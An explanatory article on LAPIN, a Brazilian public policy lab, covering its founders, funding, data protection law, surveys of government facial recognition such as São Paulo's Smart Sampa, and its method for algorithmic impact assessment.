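# LAPIN: Brazil's Public Policy and Internet Lab on AI, surveillance and data protection

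## What LAPIN is and the Brazilian law it works with

The Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet (LAPIN, or Public Policy and Internet Laboratory) is a non-profit association in Brasília that studies digital technology and campaigns on how it is regulated. Its work on artificial intelligence includes surveys of facial recognition in Brazilian government, a method for assessing how algorithms affect people's rights, and proposals for PL 2338/2023, the bill for a general Brazilian AI law. Much of this work relies on the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, and on the ANPD, the authority that enforces it.

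In August 2023, LAPIN asked for a vote in the elections of CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, on which government, business, academia and civil society all hold seats. Its *Carta de interesse em participar das eleições do CGI.br* describes LAPIN as an independent centre of research and action with three tasks: to investigate the social, economic, ethical and legal effects of the internet and other digital technologies, to inform and teach the public, and to propose solutions for Brazil and the rest of Latin America. The Datasphere Initiative, which keeps a directory of organisations that work on data, adds in its *Laboratory for Public Policy and the Internet* that people from both the public and the private sector contribute to LAPIN's work, and that LAPIN gives public decision makers technical support. LAPIN also uses its research to lobby some of the officials it advises.

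### Founders, money and ties to government

Thiago Guimarães Moraes, who trained in law and network engineering, co-founded LAPIN and sits on its council, according to *Thiago Guimarães Moraes*, his page at UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University. José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, a doctoral researcher at the University of Bonn, is also a co-founder, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira*.

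The founding date is less certain. *Laboratorio de Políticas Públicas e Internet*, an entry in the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's research portal, dates a co-founder's role to 2020. But *Bruna Santos*, an undated Internet Society biography, describes Santos as LAPIN's coordinator and mentions her recent work on the "Draft Brazilian Data Protection Bill", which Congress passed in 2018. A research group of the same name probably existed for some years before it became the present association, most likely in 2020.

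Cynthia Picolo has signed on LAPIN's behalf as executive director since at least 2023. By August 2026, the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house, was listing Felipe Rocha da Silva as co-director.

The clearest list of LAPIN's backers is in *II Seminário de Inteligência Artificial, Meio Ambiente e Justiça Socioambiental*, the announcement of a seminar on AI and the environment. It credits support from the Heinrich Böll Foundation (the foundation of the German Green party), Luminate, the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and CGI.br. The announcement gives no amounts, and the seminar's supporters may not be the same as the funders of LAPIN's general budget. None of these supporters is a technology company, though Luminate's money comes from the founder of eBay. The support from CGI.br is slightly awkward, since LAPIN has sought a vote in choosing that body's members.

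LAPIN also belongs to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a coalition of Brazilian digital rights organisations. Membership gives LAPIN, a small centre, more influence in Congress. It also makes LAPIN's own influence harder to measure separately, because CDR statements express a position agreed by many groups, and any one member may have contributed little to the coalition's successes.

LAPIN's ties to government are closer than the word "independent" might suggest. Moraes works at the ANPD as a specialist in data protection and AI governance. According to UNU-CRIS, he was its first data protection officer and later coordinated its innovation and research. The OECD's *Thiago Guimarães Moraes* lists him as a government member of the organization's expert groups on AI. Laranjeira de Pereira is a full member of the federal Central Committee on Data Governance and an adviser to the Brazilian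 AI Strategy. Picolo sits on the same committee and coordinates working groups for the strategy on behalf of the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, according to Andrade's introduction to an interview with her in *Impacts of AI and data centers in Brazil* (2026).

None of this shows that officials shape LAPIN's findings, and the overlap is useful because people who have worked inside an authority know what it can be made to do. The overlap matters most when LAPIN judges the ANPD's conduct or asks lawmakers to give the ANPD more power, because a member of LAPIN's council works there. In the 2023 letter, LAPIN describes close collaboration with public managers as part of its mission but still calls its advocacy independent. The letter doesn't explain how LAPIN handles conflicts of interest.

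### From data protection to data centres

In April 2025 the Datasphere Initiative still described two LAPIN projects, one on privacy and data protection and the other on the data economy, including open banking and data portability. Four months later LAPIN published a report on the physical infrastructure behind AI. It compared six companies that run data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Ascenty, Scala and Elea) on their governance, public commitments, impact indicators and how they involve affected people. The team presented the results at a first seminar with the Heinrich Böll Foundation and the food journalism outlet O Joio e O Trigo, and LAPIN's *I Seminário “Inteligência Artificial, Meio Ambiente e Justiça Socioambiental”* (2026) gives a summary.

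LAPIN's researchers object mainly to how companies count emissions. The location-based method counts the emissions of the grid that feeds a company's servers, while the market-based method lets the company take credit for renewable energy certificates it has bought. Buying enough certificates lowers the market-based figure even if the location-based one stays the same or rises. Power usage effectiveness, a common efficiency measure, has a similar weakness. It divides all the energy a site uses by the energy that reaches the computers, so it can improve every year while the site's total consumption grows. The researchers found that growth was cancelling out the efficiency gains, and that the companies' reports left out the mining behind the hardware. Studying companies' disclosures is a sound way to find gaps between their slogans and their reported numbers, but it cannot measure how a data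 centre affects the town around it.

For that, LAPIN has turned to a single case, the data centre planned for TikTok in Caucaia, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, on land that the Anacé Indigenous people claim. Anacé leaders told the seminar that they had learned of the project from the press, without the prior consultation that Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization requires. They said they had occupied the state environmental agency in protest in August 2025. LAPIN published a note supporting them that month. In December the federal Indigenous agency, FUNAI, asked the state to suspend the installation licence because of the lack of consultation, according to Folha de São Paulo's *FUNAI requests suspension of TikTok data centre licence* (2025).

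In a joint submission, LAPIN, the consumer institute Idec and a Latin American research institute put the data centre's expected demand at about 5,040 megawatt-hours a day, as much electricity as 2.2 million people use (Dias, Nascimento and colleagues, *Contribuição sobre tecnologias relacionadas às mudanças climáticas*). They took the figure from reporting by Intercept Brasil. They add that Caucaia had water crises in 16 of the past 21 years and that an expert examination for federal prosecutors found plans for about 120 diesel generators at a site advertised as fully renewable. In her interview with Andrade, Picolo said that the data centre would use roughly as much electricity as the whole of Ceará, but the submission's figure does not support this because 2.2 million people are about a quarter of the state's population.

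In the submission, Dias and colleagues call for absolute caps on the energy and water that data centres use, a ban on meeting climate targets with carbon credits, and a right for affected peoples to veto projects that threaten their way of life. These are political choices, and a reader who accepts every measurement in the text could still prefer charging for water to capping its use.

LAPIN has directly opposed the government on tax policy. A provisional measure of 2025 offered tax relief to data centres whose owners reserved 10 per cent of capacity for the domestic market, and it cut the companies' obligations by a fifth in the North, Northeast and Centre-West. In a technical note, LAPIN asked the government to remove the regional discount, arguing that it weakened requirements in the country's most vulnerable territories. Picolo called the overall approach "surrenderist" while she was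 coordinating working groups for a federal ministry, which is some evidence that a government role does not stop LAPIN from criticising the government. It is weaker evidence that LAPIN would criticise the ANPD, which was not involved in the dispute.

LAPIN lost this dispute. The measure stalled, but the government's replacement bill passed the Senate around the start of September 2026, as Cruz and Dias (2026) recount with dismay in *O Redata avançou e a sociedade ficou de fora*. President Lula signed the incentives into law later that month, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil president approves tax incentives for data centre industry*. A separate bill to regulate AI data centres, PL 3018/2024, was still before a Senate committee in August 2026. The Senado Federal's *26ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2026) lists Rocha da Silva, the Anacé chief Roberto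 and two other speakers from LAPIN's first seminar as guests, so the seminars have helped to assemble a group of witnesses as well as an audience.

### The data protection law

The LGPD (Law 13.709/2018) binds both public bodies and companies. It covers personal data, which means any information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as the name on a bus pass. Article 5 defines a narrower class, sensitive data, which includes data on health, religion, political opinion, and racial or ethnic origin. It also includes biometric data, such as the numerical template that software computes from a face to recognise its owner.

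The law requires the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data, to have a legal basis for doing so. Article 7 lists ten for ordinary data, including consent, a legal obligation and the controller's legitimate interest. Article 11 has a shorter list for sensitive data, which leaves out legitimate interest. A public body may process ordinary data to carry out a policy based on a statute, a regulation or just a contract or agreement, but for sensitive data the policy must be based on a statute or regulation. A city that starts scanning faces based only on an agreement with a supplier therefore has a legal problem, even if the software works.

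Article 20 gives people the right to request a review of decisions that are made solely by automated means and affect their interests, such as a credit score or a personality profile. The controller must explain the criteria on request, subject to trade secrets, and if it withholds them on that ground, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. The original 2018 text required a human to carry out the review, but a provisional measure removed that requirement. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the change. As the article stands, a second automated process could arguably carry out the review. If an official glances at the output and approves it, the decision may no longer count as solely automated, and the article would not apply.

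The LGPD provides for a data protection impact report (RIPD in Portuguese), in which the controller describes the processing that could endanger civil liberties and fundamental rights, and the safeguards against that danger. Article 38 lets the ANPD order a controller to write one, and article 32 lets it ask public bodies to publish theirs. But the law has no general rule that a controller must finish and publish a report before starting to use a system, and outsiders may never learn whether one exists.

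Article 4 of the LGPD exempts processing carried out exclusively for public security, national defence, state security, or the investigation and prosecution of crimes. Lawmakers intended a separate statute to cover this processing, and article 4 requires its measures to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and to respect due process and the general principles of data protection. That statute was not in place when the LGPD took effect in September 2020. A commission of jurists gave the Chamber of Deputies a draft of it two months later.

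The size of the gap depends a good deal on the word "exclusively". The exclusion covers cameras that a police force runs only to find fugitives, but not a transport company's use of the same cameras to catch fare dodgers. The Constitution also still applies, and it has listed data protection among the fundamental rights since an amendment of February 2022. Someone who objects to police facial recognition can still go to court, but has to argue from broad principles, while a passenger or customer challenging a company could cite a specific article.

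### What the ANPD can do

The ANPD writes rules and guidance under the LGPD, investigates, demands information and imposes sanctions. It can fine a company up to 2 per cent of its Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per infringement. It cannot fine public bodies, but it can warn them, publicise the infringement, order the deletion of data, or suspend or prohibit the processing. Suspension or prohibition might be worse than a fine for a ministry with a new camera network. The LGPD gives the ANPD no licensing power, so public bodies do not need its approval before they deploy a system.

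The ANPD began inside the Presidency of the Republic, even though it has to supervise the federal government. A 2022 law made it an autarchy, a public entity with its own legal personality and budget. In September 2025 a provisional measure made it a regulatory agency, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados, though Congress must approve such a measure for it to become permanent. In the same month, a new law on protecting children online expanded the ANPD's work.

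The ANPD has much weaker powers over public security. Article 4 directs it to issue technical opinions or recommendations on the excluded activities and to request impact reports from those responsible. If a police force ignores an opinion, the ANPD has no clear power under the LGPD to punish it or turn off the cameras.

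## Surveys of facial recognition and other AI in Brazilian government

Brazilian public bodies don't need a regulator's approval to start using facial recognition, so information about who uses it is scattered. In late 2020 LAPIN requested some of this information under the Access to Information Law, sending 33 requests to state security departments, police forces, city halls and transport services. It also questioned two federal bodies, the tax authority and SERPRO (the state company that processes the government's data). LAPIN's researchers combined the answers with procurement records, press reports and interviews in the Brazilian chapter of *Tecnologia de vigilância na América Latina* (Pisanu, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), published by the digital rights group Access Now. LAPIN also wrote a separate study of facial recognition in public administration, *Vigilância Automatizada*.

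### What officials told LAPIN

By the time LAPIN finished the chapter, only five bodies had not replied: state departments in Ceará and Piauí, and the city halls of Anápolis, Pilar and Arapiraca. Most replies were generic, so LAPIN filed administrative appeals for more information. SERPRO, citing trade secrets, refused to name its equipment suppliers or give its system's accuracy, even after LAPIN had exhausted its appeals. LAPIN was then considering a lawsuit.

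Many of the uses the researchers found had little to do with policing. In Alagoas, 102 municipalities used facial recognition to verify the identities of people in social programmes, such as pregnant women and the families of malnourished children. Schools used it to take attendance and plan meals. About 2,000 buses in Brasília had facial recognition cameras. In São Paulo, bus cameras were meant to check that free travel cards were being used by their owners, but they captured an image of everyone who boarded. The network carried more than 1.5 million people a day. None of these uses exclusively serves public security, so the LGPD applies to them in full.

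LAPIN worried most about systems that companies had "donated" to local governments, which then tested them on the public. A donation may let a city skip the tender, and with it much of the paperwork that outsiders could ask to see. LAPIN also wrote that it had found no traditional, open procurement. That claim seems too strong, because São Paulo's metro bought its system from Ireland-based Johnson Controls through an international tender, which Pisanu and colleagues describe in the same report.

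Some contracts cost a city almost nothing. *The grey-zones of public-private surveillance* (Ramiro and Cruz, 2023) describes a plan in Recife for a supplier to pay for street kiosks with facial recognition, Wi-Fi and advertising screens, and to earn the money back by renting out the screens. Ramiro and Cruz argue that such partnerships give a private supplier the legitimacy of a public service without a public body's duty to explain itself.

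The few technical answers that LAPIN received were hard to use. Bahia's security department replied that its system alerts the police when a match reaches 90 per cent probability, and the city of Campina Grande claimed an accuracy above 85 per cent. As the LAPIN researcher Almeida explains in *Os grandes irmãos* (2022), the software scores how similar a face's template is to each one in a database. Bahia's 90 per cent is the score that triggers an alert, and it doesn't measure how often an alert points to the wrong person (a false positive) or how often the system misses a wanted person (a false negative). Neither government supplied those error rates, or any results for different skin colours or lighting.

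Officials also had few rules to follow. By mid-2020 at least four states had laws on facial recognition, three covering stadiums and one covering intercity transport. LAPIN judged that these laws gave people little or no protection. A Federal District law of November 2020 went further and required a person to review each match before anyone acted on it, but it set out no procedure for people to exercise their rights. Meanwhile, the Justice Ministry was promoting facial recognition through Ordinance 793 of 2019. In 2025 it issued Ordinance 961, with guidelines on police use of information technology.

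### The transparency index

In 2024 LAPIN returned to the subject in a joint study with CESeC, a security research centre at Candido Mendes University in Rio de Janeiro. *Vigilância por lentes opacas* ("Surveillance through opaque lenses") covers 50 public security projects from all five regions of Brazil. It measures active transparency (what a public body publishes without being asked) and passive transparency (what it discloses on request), and ranks the projects on an index.

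Transparency was low across the projects, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition*. More than 70 per cent of the projects gave no information on how the authorities had acquired the system, and around 80 per cent had no impact report. Four in five agencies did not say how many people they had arrested using the technology. When the researchers asked about false positives, most agencies gave no information, and others said it was confidential.

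The researchers could not tell whether many of the agencies have any error data. A police force that has never counted its system's errors does not know how well the system works, whereas one that keeps its figures secret could still publish them. The researchers also could not tell whether impact reports were being kept secret or did not exist.

Bahia, one of the few states that gave the researchers an arrest count, reported 1,750 arrests in six years, the highest number in the study. More than half were for minor matters such as theft and unpaid child support. LAPIN's earlier chapter had put Bahia's total at just over 200 by August 2020, so most of the arrests came later.

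The index measures disclosure, not performance, so a force with an accurate system would score badly if it published nothing. The paper nevertheless calls for Brazil to ban facial recognition, especially in public security. Secrecy alone does not justify a ban, since the obvious remedy is to require publication.

### How far the technology has spread

CESeC's Panóptico project has tracked police facial recognition since 2020. It counted 195 projects in 2023, including 45 in Goiás, 21 in Amazonas and only 12 in São Paulo, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, saw no connection between where the projects were and where crime or population was highest.

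The numbers have more than doubled since then. Working with the Federal Public Defender's Office, CESeC counted 337 active projects that could watch 81 million people. In April 2025 there were 376 projects covering nearly 83 million people, or 40 per cent of the population, according to the bilingual newspaper The Brasilians. By September 2025 there were 442 projects covering 87 million people, according to Nunes's presentation for the Chamber of Deputies, *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*.

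Panóptico counts a project as "active" if it is in use, in occasional use, in testing or still out to tender, so some of the 442 projects may not have scanned any faces yet. The population figures count everyone the systems could watch, which is many more people than those whose faces the police have compared with a list.

The mapping put public investment at 160 million reais or more, based on answers from 23 of the 27 states (counting the Federal District). Amazonas, Maranhão, Paraíba and Sergipe did not answer, and Amazonas had the second-highest number of projects in 2023. The real total is probably much higher. São Paulo's Smart Sampa contract alone was worth 9.8 million reais a month, or about 118 million a year, although that covers a whole camera network as well as the face matching.

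Melo read the programmes that the mayors of Brazil's 15 largest cities filed for the 2024 elections and found a wider range of surveillance technology than a similar study found in 2022. The Chamber of Deputies has also passed PL 1.828/2023, a bill that would allow more facial surveillance, and sent it to the Senate, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Transparent monitoring for sustainability through DPIs*.

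### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban usually start with the people police have wrongly stopped or jailed. During the 2019 Copa América in Rio de Janeiro, police said they had served 63 arrest warrants using facial recognition around the Maracanã stadium. The press found two errors from that period. In one, the system confused a suspect with someone already in prison, and in the other, police held a man for several days before noticing their mistake. More recently, officers at Rio's Bonsucesso station stopped a man named Natan and showed him a photograph of somebody else with a head injury. When he asked why they had come straight to him, they pointed to a camera across the station, according to Brasil de Fato.

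These cases show that errors happen, but not how often. *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Rodrigues, 2025) reports the 2025 mapping's claim that over half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition picked out the wrong person. São Paulo's published figures are much better, so the claim should not be applied to every city.

Race is central to the argument. Campaigners often cite a 2019 finding that 90 per cent of the people arrested with facial recognition were black. A network of security researchers had identified 151 cases in four states but knew the person's race in only 42 of them, and 38 of those people were black. The share is still far above the 56 per cent of Brazilians who are black or brown, but it measures arrests rather than errors. If warrants fall disproportionately on black people, police will arrest them disproportionately even with a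 flawless system. Many supporters of a ban see this as part of the problem, because the cameras would make an unequal system of policing more efficient. Nunes adds that studies from 2025 still find racial bias in the software, despite its technical progress.

Other objections would apply even if the software made no errors. To find one fugitive in a crowd, it has to process the faces of everyone else there, and people who know this may stay away from a protest. Ramiro and Cruz point to demonstrators in Hong Kong and Moscow who hid their faces behind masks, paint and umbrellas. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, takes the view in *De Olho nos Vigilantes* (2025) that the risks of police facial recognition outweigh any possible benefit. That judgement depends on how much weight to give privacy and free assembly, so measuring error rates cannot settle it.

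LAPIN has argued for both strict rules and prohibition. Almeida's article discusses the minimum conditions for legitimate police use and takes three of them from a European Union directive: a specific purpose, necessity and transparency. At about the same time, in *Nota Técnica PL 865/2019* (2021), LAPIN, Access Now and the Rio research institute ITS urged a full veto of a bill to install facial recognition in São Paulo's metro and train stations, calling the bill unconstitutional and contrary to the public interest. By 2024, LAPIN and CESeC were asking for a general ban.

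CESeC's mapping with the Public Defender's Office has milder recommendations. The Brasilians lists public access to contracts, training for officials, time limits on storing biometric data, tighter control of private operators, and court permission before investigators use information from the technology. These rules would leave the cameras running, and they would work only if someone could check that the police obeyed them. The transparency survey does help the case for a ban here, because if most agencies won't reveal how many people they have arrested, outsiders are unlikely to be able to check how long they store facial data. A supporter of regulation could reply that agencies disclose little because nobody requires them to, and that at least one large city has begun to publish its results.

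### São Paulo's Smart Sampa

São Paulo's municipal camera network, Smart Sampa, compares faces in the street with a national database of arrest warrants and also looks for missing people. In April 2025 the city celebrated the capture of its 1,000th fugitive, a 70-year-old man with a 32-year sentence for rape whom the system had identified as he entered a health clinic. ABCD Jornal's *Smart Sampa alcança a marca de 1.000 foragidos da Justiça capturados* reports that city officials argued that each such arrest prevents many crimes and cited a poll with 89 per cent approval. INCLO describes a case in which facial recognition misidentified a person at a São Paulo health unit.

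By late March 2026, Smart Sampa had more than 40,000 cameras and had led to the capture of 2,915 fugitives, according to Correio da Manhã's *Smart Sampa auxiliou em 4 mil prisões em flagrante em São Paulo* (2026). The city also credits it with 4,010 arrests of people caught in the act. Those arrests are weak evidence about facial recognition, because an officer watching an ordinary camera can see a robbery without knowing who the robber is.

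São Paulo's city government publishes far more than most of the agencies in the 2024 study. Officers stopped 1,334 people because of facial recognition alerts between 22 May and 22 November 2025, according to *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*, the city's second transparency report on the system. Along with these figures, the city released its operating procedure and a data protection impact report.

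| What happened after the stop | People | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested on an active warrant | 1,198 | 89.8% |
| Taken to a police station and released: warrant no longer valid | 88 | 6.6% |
| Taken to a police station and released: wrong face | 36 | 2.7% |
| Taken to a police station and released: error in records | 5 | 0.4% |
| Released on the spot after showing documents | 7 | 0.5% |

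So about one stop in ten ended with the person going free. Out-of-date warrants caused more than twice as many of these detentions as mistaken face matches, and half of those warrants were for unpaid child support. To prevent the 88 detentions over out-of-date warrants, courts would have had to update the warrant database on time, since better face matching would not have helped.

Police took 36 people to a station in this period because of mistaken matches. The city states that facial recognition errors led to no arrests, which is true only if an arrest means a formal one. BSS's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, describes mistaken arrests under Smart Sampa, though not necessarily from the same six months.

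City staff check every alert before officers approach anyone. The published indicators start with the stop, so the 2.7 per cent figure leaves out false alerts that staff caught and is not the software's error rate. After its first transparency report, the city raised the minimum similarity score from 90 to 92 per cent, and it says this reduced false positives. A higher threshold normally causes the software to miss more wanted people, and the indicators don't cover that either.

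The racial figures are also incomplete, because the warrant database had no colour listed for 592 of the 1,198 people arrested. Of the other 606, 58 per cent were black or brown, compared with 90 per cent in the 2019 sample. The share among all those arrested could be quite different.

It is harder still to show that Smart Sampa makes the city safer. The police would have found some of the fugitives anyway, and nobody knows how many. The network grew by 88 per cent between November 2024 and September 2025, but arrests rose by only about a fifth, from the 1,000 that the city announced for roughly the first six months to 1,198 in the second reporting period. Perhaps the easiest fugitives to find were caught first, or many of the new cameras are badly placed for capturing faces. Half of the cameras in the network are private ones connected by companies, shops and residents.

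Nunes cites a comparison study that found no significant change in crime from Smart Sampa. This is better evidence than an arrest count, though CESeC campaigns against the technology and an independent replication would be useful. In Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*, a Panóptico researcher says that street robbery and violent crime in Salvador did not change significantly between 2019 and 2022, and that crime in Rio rose during the 2019 pilot. These two comparisons are weaker as she presents them, because a trend in one city cannot separate the effect of its cameras from the many other causes of changes in crime.

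Even if crime did not fall, the city could still defend Smart Sampa by arguing that convicted rapists should serve their sentences and missing people should get home. Residents would have to decide whether those results justify scanning everyone who walks past. They would also have to trust the city to protect the images. According to Data Privacy Brasil, login details for Smart Sampa were exposed for almost a year and gave access to images from thousands of its cameras.

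## Legal analysis and the method for algorithmic impact assessment

Two of LAPIN's co-founders, Thiago Guimarães Moraes and José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, were writing about the law on facial recognition before LAPIN's surveys appeared. *Smile, you are being identified!* (Moraes, Almeida and Pereira, 2020) examined the technology's use in Brazil's public spaces and in private spaces open to the public.

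The paper quotes the LGPD's exemption for public security alongside a 1983 law that defines private security. Under that definition, a shop that scans its visitors for known thieves is doing private security, so it would struggle to claim the exemption. It would also need a legal basis under article 11, which covers sensitive data. One such basis is preventing fraud when an electronic system identifies or authenticates someone. That fits a bank checking a customer's face against the customer's own record much better than a shop comparing everyone who walks in with a list of suspects. The paper also cites the case of the clothing chain Hering. The consumer institute Idec complained about the chain's use of facial recognition, and Hering was penalised for it.

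Moraes and colleagues name three harms: inaccuracy, a lack of transparency, and the normalisation of surveillance as people get used to it. They propose non-binding guidelines, oversight, international standards and regulatory sandboxes, where organisations test products under a regulator's supervision. Some of their safeguards come from surveillance rulings by Europe's two highest courts, which Brazilian judges can draw on but don't have to follow.

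Standards and oversight could make the cameras more accurate and their owners more open, but would do little about normalisation. They might speed it up, because people may accept well-regulated cameras more readily. All four proposals also assume that the technology stays in use, whereas by 2024 LAPIN was asking for a general ban.

### A data protection law for the police

None of this settles what the police may do, because the LGPD leaves their work to a separate statute. In November 2020, a commission of jurists gave the Chamber of Deputies a draft of that statute, informally called the "LGPD Penal". According to ITS Rio's *Comentários ao Anteprojeto de Lei de Proteção de Dados* (2021), the draft would have barred mass, untargeted use of facial recognition without prior court authorisation. A judge could presumably approve a search for one fugitive at one station, but a permanent network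 that scans everybody would be hard to fit within that rule.

The draft also named the National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, as the supervisor for this kind of data and didn't mention the ANPD. Different authorities could then supervise the same cameras, depending on whether the police or a transport company was using them.

Such a law would cover more than facial recognition. Investigators of financial crime also depend on personal data, and ENCCLA, the government's network against corruption and money laundering, compared the draft with international conventions and proposed changes in *Ação 04/2021* (2021). A rival bill, PL 1515/2022, followed. LAPIN's *Análise comparativa entre o anteprojeto de LGPD Penal e o PL 1515/2022* (2022) treats the draft and the bill as the main proposals and starts from the position that Congress has to regulate the activities the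 LGPD left out.

*Proteção de dados e vigilância na segurança pública brasileira* (Lobato and Trinks, 2025) still described a regulatory gap five years after the jurists delivered their draft. Meanwhile, the Chamber has passed the separate bill that would allow more facial surveillance, so that bill may become law before the safeguards do.

### Why LAPIN wanted another kind of assessment

A public body or company can examine a system's risks without waiting for Congress to legislate. The LGPD already provides for a data protection impact report (RIPD). LAPIN has promoted it, and speakers at a workshop recorded in LAPIN's *O risco do algoritmo* discussed using these reports against algorithmic discrimination. But Lemos, Buarque and colleagues (2023) argue in LAPIN's guide to algorithmic impact assessment, *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais*, that the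 RIPD is too narrow because it covers only the risks that processing personal data poses to the people whose data it is. An algorithmic impact assessment also covers non-personal data, the design and unpredictability of the algorithm, and ethical questions that the law may not reach.

The difference is clearest for a system that uses no personal data. Software that uses anonymous crime totals to send police patrols to certain streets could harm residents, and nobody would have to write an RIPD. The gap is smaller for facial recognition, because every face is personal data and the LGPD's definition of the RIPD refers to civil liberties and fundamental rights. A thorough RIPD could therefore address most of the same issues. Lemos and colleagues also call the RIPD mandatory whenever processing may endanger those rights. They cite article 5, but it only defines the document, and article 38 only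 lets the ANPD demand one.

They assign the assessment to whoever is responsible for the system at the time. The developer should assess it at the design stage and again when development ends. An operator that buys a system and runs it on its own data should assess it before use. Either should repeat the assessment after a substantial change, such as new training data or a new purpose, and otherwise every year or two.

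Deciding which systems need an assessment is harder. A fixed list of risky sectors and uses is easy to apply but misses new ones, while a case-by-case inquiry catches more but leaves more to the assessor's judgement. Lemos and colleagues want to use both. They also suggest their own two-part test, which a system meets if it makes automated decisions on a large scale and could cause one of a list of harms, such as discrimination, financial loss or self-censorship. Taken literally, this test would leave out a small clinic's software for setting drug doses, even though a mistake there could kill someone. On the next page they give a better rule, that every high-risk application should have an assessment.

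The method combines several existing models. The British and Spanish data protection authorities had extended the data protection impact assessment to AI. LAPIN took the lawfulness check from an AI impact assessment published in 2018 by ECP, a Dutch platform for government, business and civil society. The risk step comes from Open Loop, a programme backed by Facebook that tested an impact assessment with ten companies. The proportionality check and the prior consultation of a supervisor come from the European Union's data protection regulation.

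### The eight steps, with a hypothetical camera network

Suppose a Brazilian city wants cameras that find people with outstanding arrest warrants. The figures here are invented. The cameras scan the faces of 1,000,000 different people, 100 of whom are wanted. The software finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
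| No alert | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of roughly 1,090 alerts are correct, or about 8 per cent. The software correctly ignores 99.9 per cent of people who aren't wanted, but there are about 10,000 of them for every wanted person, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

In **Step 1**, the assessor describes the system in detail, including its context, purpose, logic, data and training, the people it affects, its benefits and the laws that apply to it. The city should write that the purpose is to find people with arrest warrants, because "improving public safety" would be too vague to test later.

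A system's purpose is easy to misstate, as happens in LAPIN's own running example, a system that moderates content on a social network. Lemos and colleagues give its purpose as sharing and transmitting information, but that is the purpose of the social network. The moderation system exists to remove posts.

**Step 2** is to check whether the purpose, and the way the system pursues it, are lawful. The mistake about content moderation affects this step too, because Lemos and colleagues conclude that sharing information is lawful, which doesn't establish whether the removals are. They also strongly recommend an ethical review using principles such as the OECD's.

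If the city's cameras serve only public security, most of the LGPD doesn't apply, and the assessor has to work from the Constitution and any local law. Under the jurists' draft, the camera network would probably be illegal without court authorisation. The template has the assessor record whether the system is lawful, but it doesn't state that an unlawful project must stop.

**Step 3** is to decide whether to involve outsiders, including researchers, civil society, public authorities and the people affected. Lemos and colleagues highly recommend doing so for systems with a broad reach, such as facial recognition in a metro. In that case, the city could hold public hearings and invite specialists in racial inequality to comment. It could also decide against it, as long as it writes down its reasons.

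In **Step 4**, the assessor identifies the risks, starting from a list of 15 values such as equality, privacy and due process. For each value, the assessor describes the concrete harm and estimates how likely and severe it is. Lemos and colleagues insist on doing this from the point of view of the person affected.

That instruction matters a great deal in the city's case because two very different probabilities describe the same error. Someone who isn't wanted has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an alert when passing a camera, but each alert has a 92 per cent chance of pointing to the wrong person. The method doesn't specify which probability to use, so a city that wanted a low score could report only the first. The city should report both, along with the expected 1,000 false alerts.

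An average error rate can also hide which groups face more risk. Suppose half of the people scanned are black, and the software wrongly flags 0.15 per cent of them and 0.05 per cent of everyone else. The overall rate is still 0.1 per cent, but about 750 of the 1,000 false alerts are for black people. As evidence of such gaps, Lemos and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial systems made more mistakes with black women. That study tested software that guesses a person's gender, so it is only indirect evidence about matching faces to a warrant list. The city would need to test its own system on each group.

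In its 2024 study of biometrics, the ANPD stresses how badly a wrong match can hurt someone, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil's data privacy regulator looks at biometrics and facial recognition*. Some harms, such as the effect on protests, don't depend on errors.

Lemos and colleagues also ask assessors to consider unintended effects. They give the example of Gaak, a robot at an English science centre. Staff left it alone for 15 minutes, and it got out of its arena and reached the car park, where a car hit it. With cameras, the more likely unintended effect is a new use, such as looking for truants.

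**Step 5** matches each risk to its source and to a safeguard. For content moderation, LAPIN suggests that a person review the removals. The city could likewise have staff check every alert. If they rejected 95 per cent of the false alerts and kept all the true ones, officers would stop 90 people correctly and 50 by mistake. That is a large improvement, but more than a third of the stops would still be wrong.

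Real reviewers would probably also reject some true alerts, and they might trust the software too much when two faces look alike. INCLO's questions about police facial recognition include whether the human in the loop is really a safeguard. The city could test this by adding known false matches to the queue and counting how many the staff catch.

In **Step 6**, the assessor judges proportionality by asking whether the system helps to achieve its purpose and whether a reasonable, less intrusive method would get the same result. The city's network easily passes the first test, since it finds 90 of the 100 wanted people. For the second, the assessor would have to know how many of those 90 the police could have found by other means, such as visiting their last known addresses. If the police could have found 80 of them, the cameras add only ten people.

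Courts often ask a third question, whether the benefit is worth the burden. LAPIN's instructions leave it out, although its moderation example weighs users' free speech against the rights of the victims of hate speech. This third question is the most important one for the city. Many residents might accept 50 mistaken stops and a million scans to find 90 wanted murderers, but probably not to find 90 people behind on child support. The error rates are the same in both cases, so the assessor also has to know what the warrants are for.

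**Step 7** deals with the risk that remains. If it is acceptable, the assessor explains why and plans how to repair any damage. If it is still high, Lemos and colleagues recommend consulting a supervisory authority before the system goes live. They admit there is no clear definition of acceptable risk and that each assessor will reach their own conclusion. They point out that IBM stopped developing facial recognition because of the risks, while other companies kept selling it.

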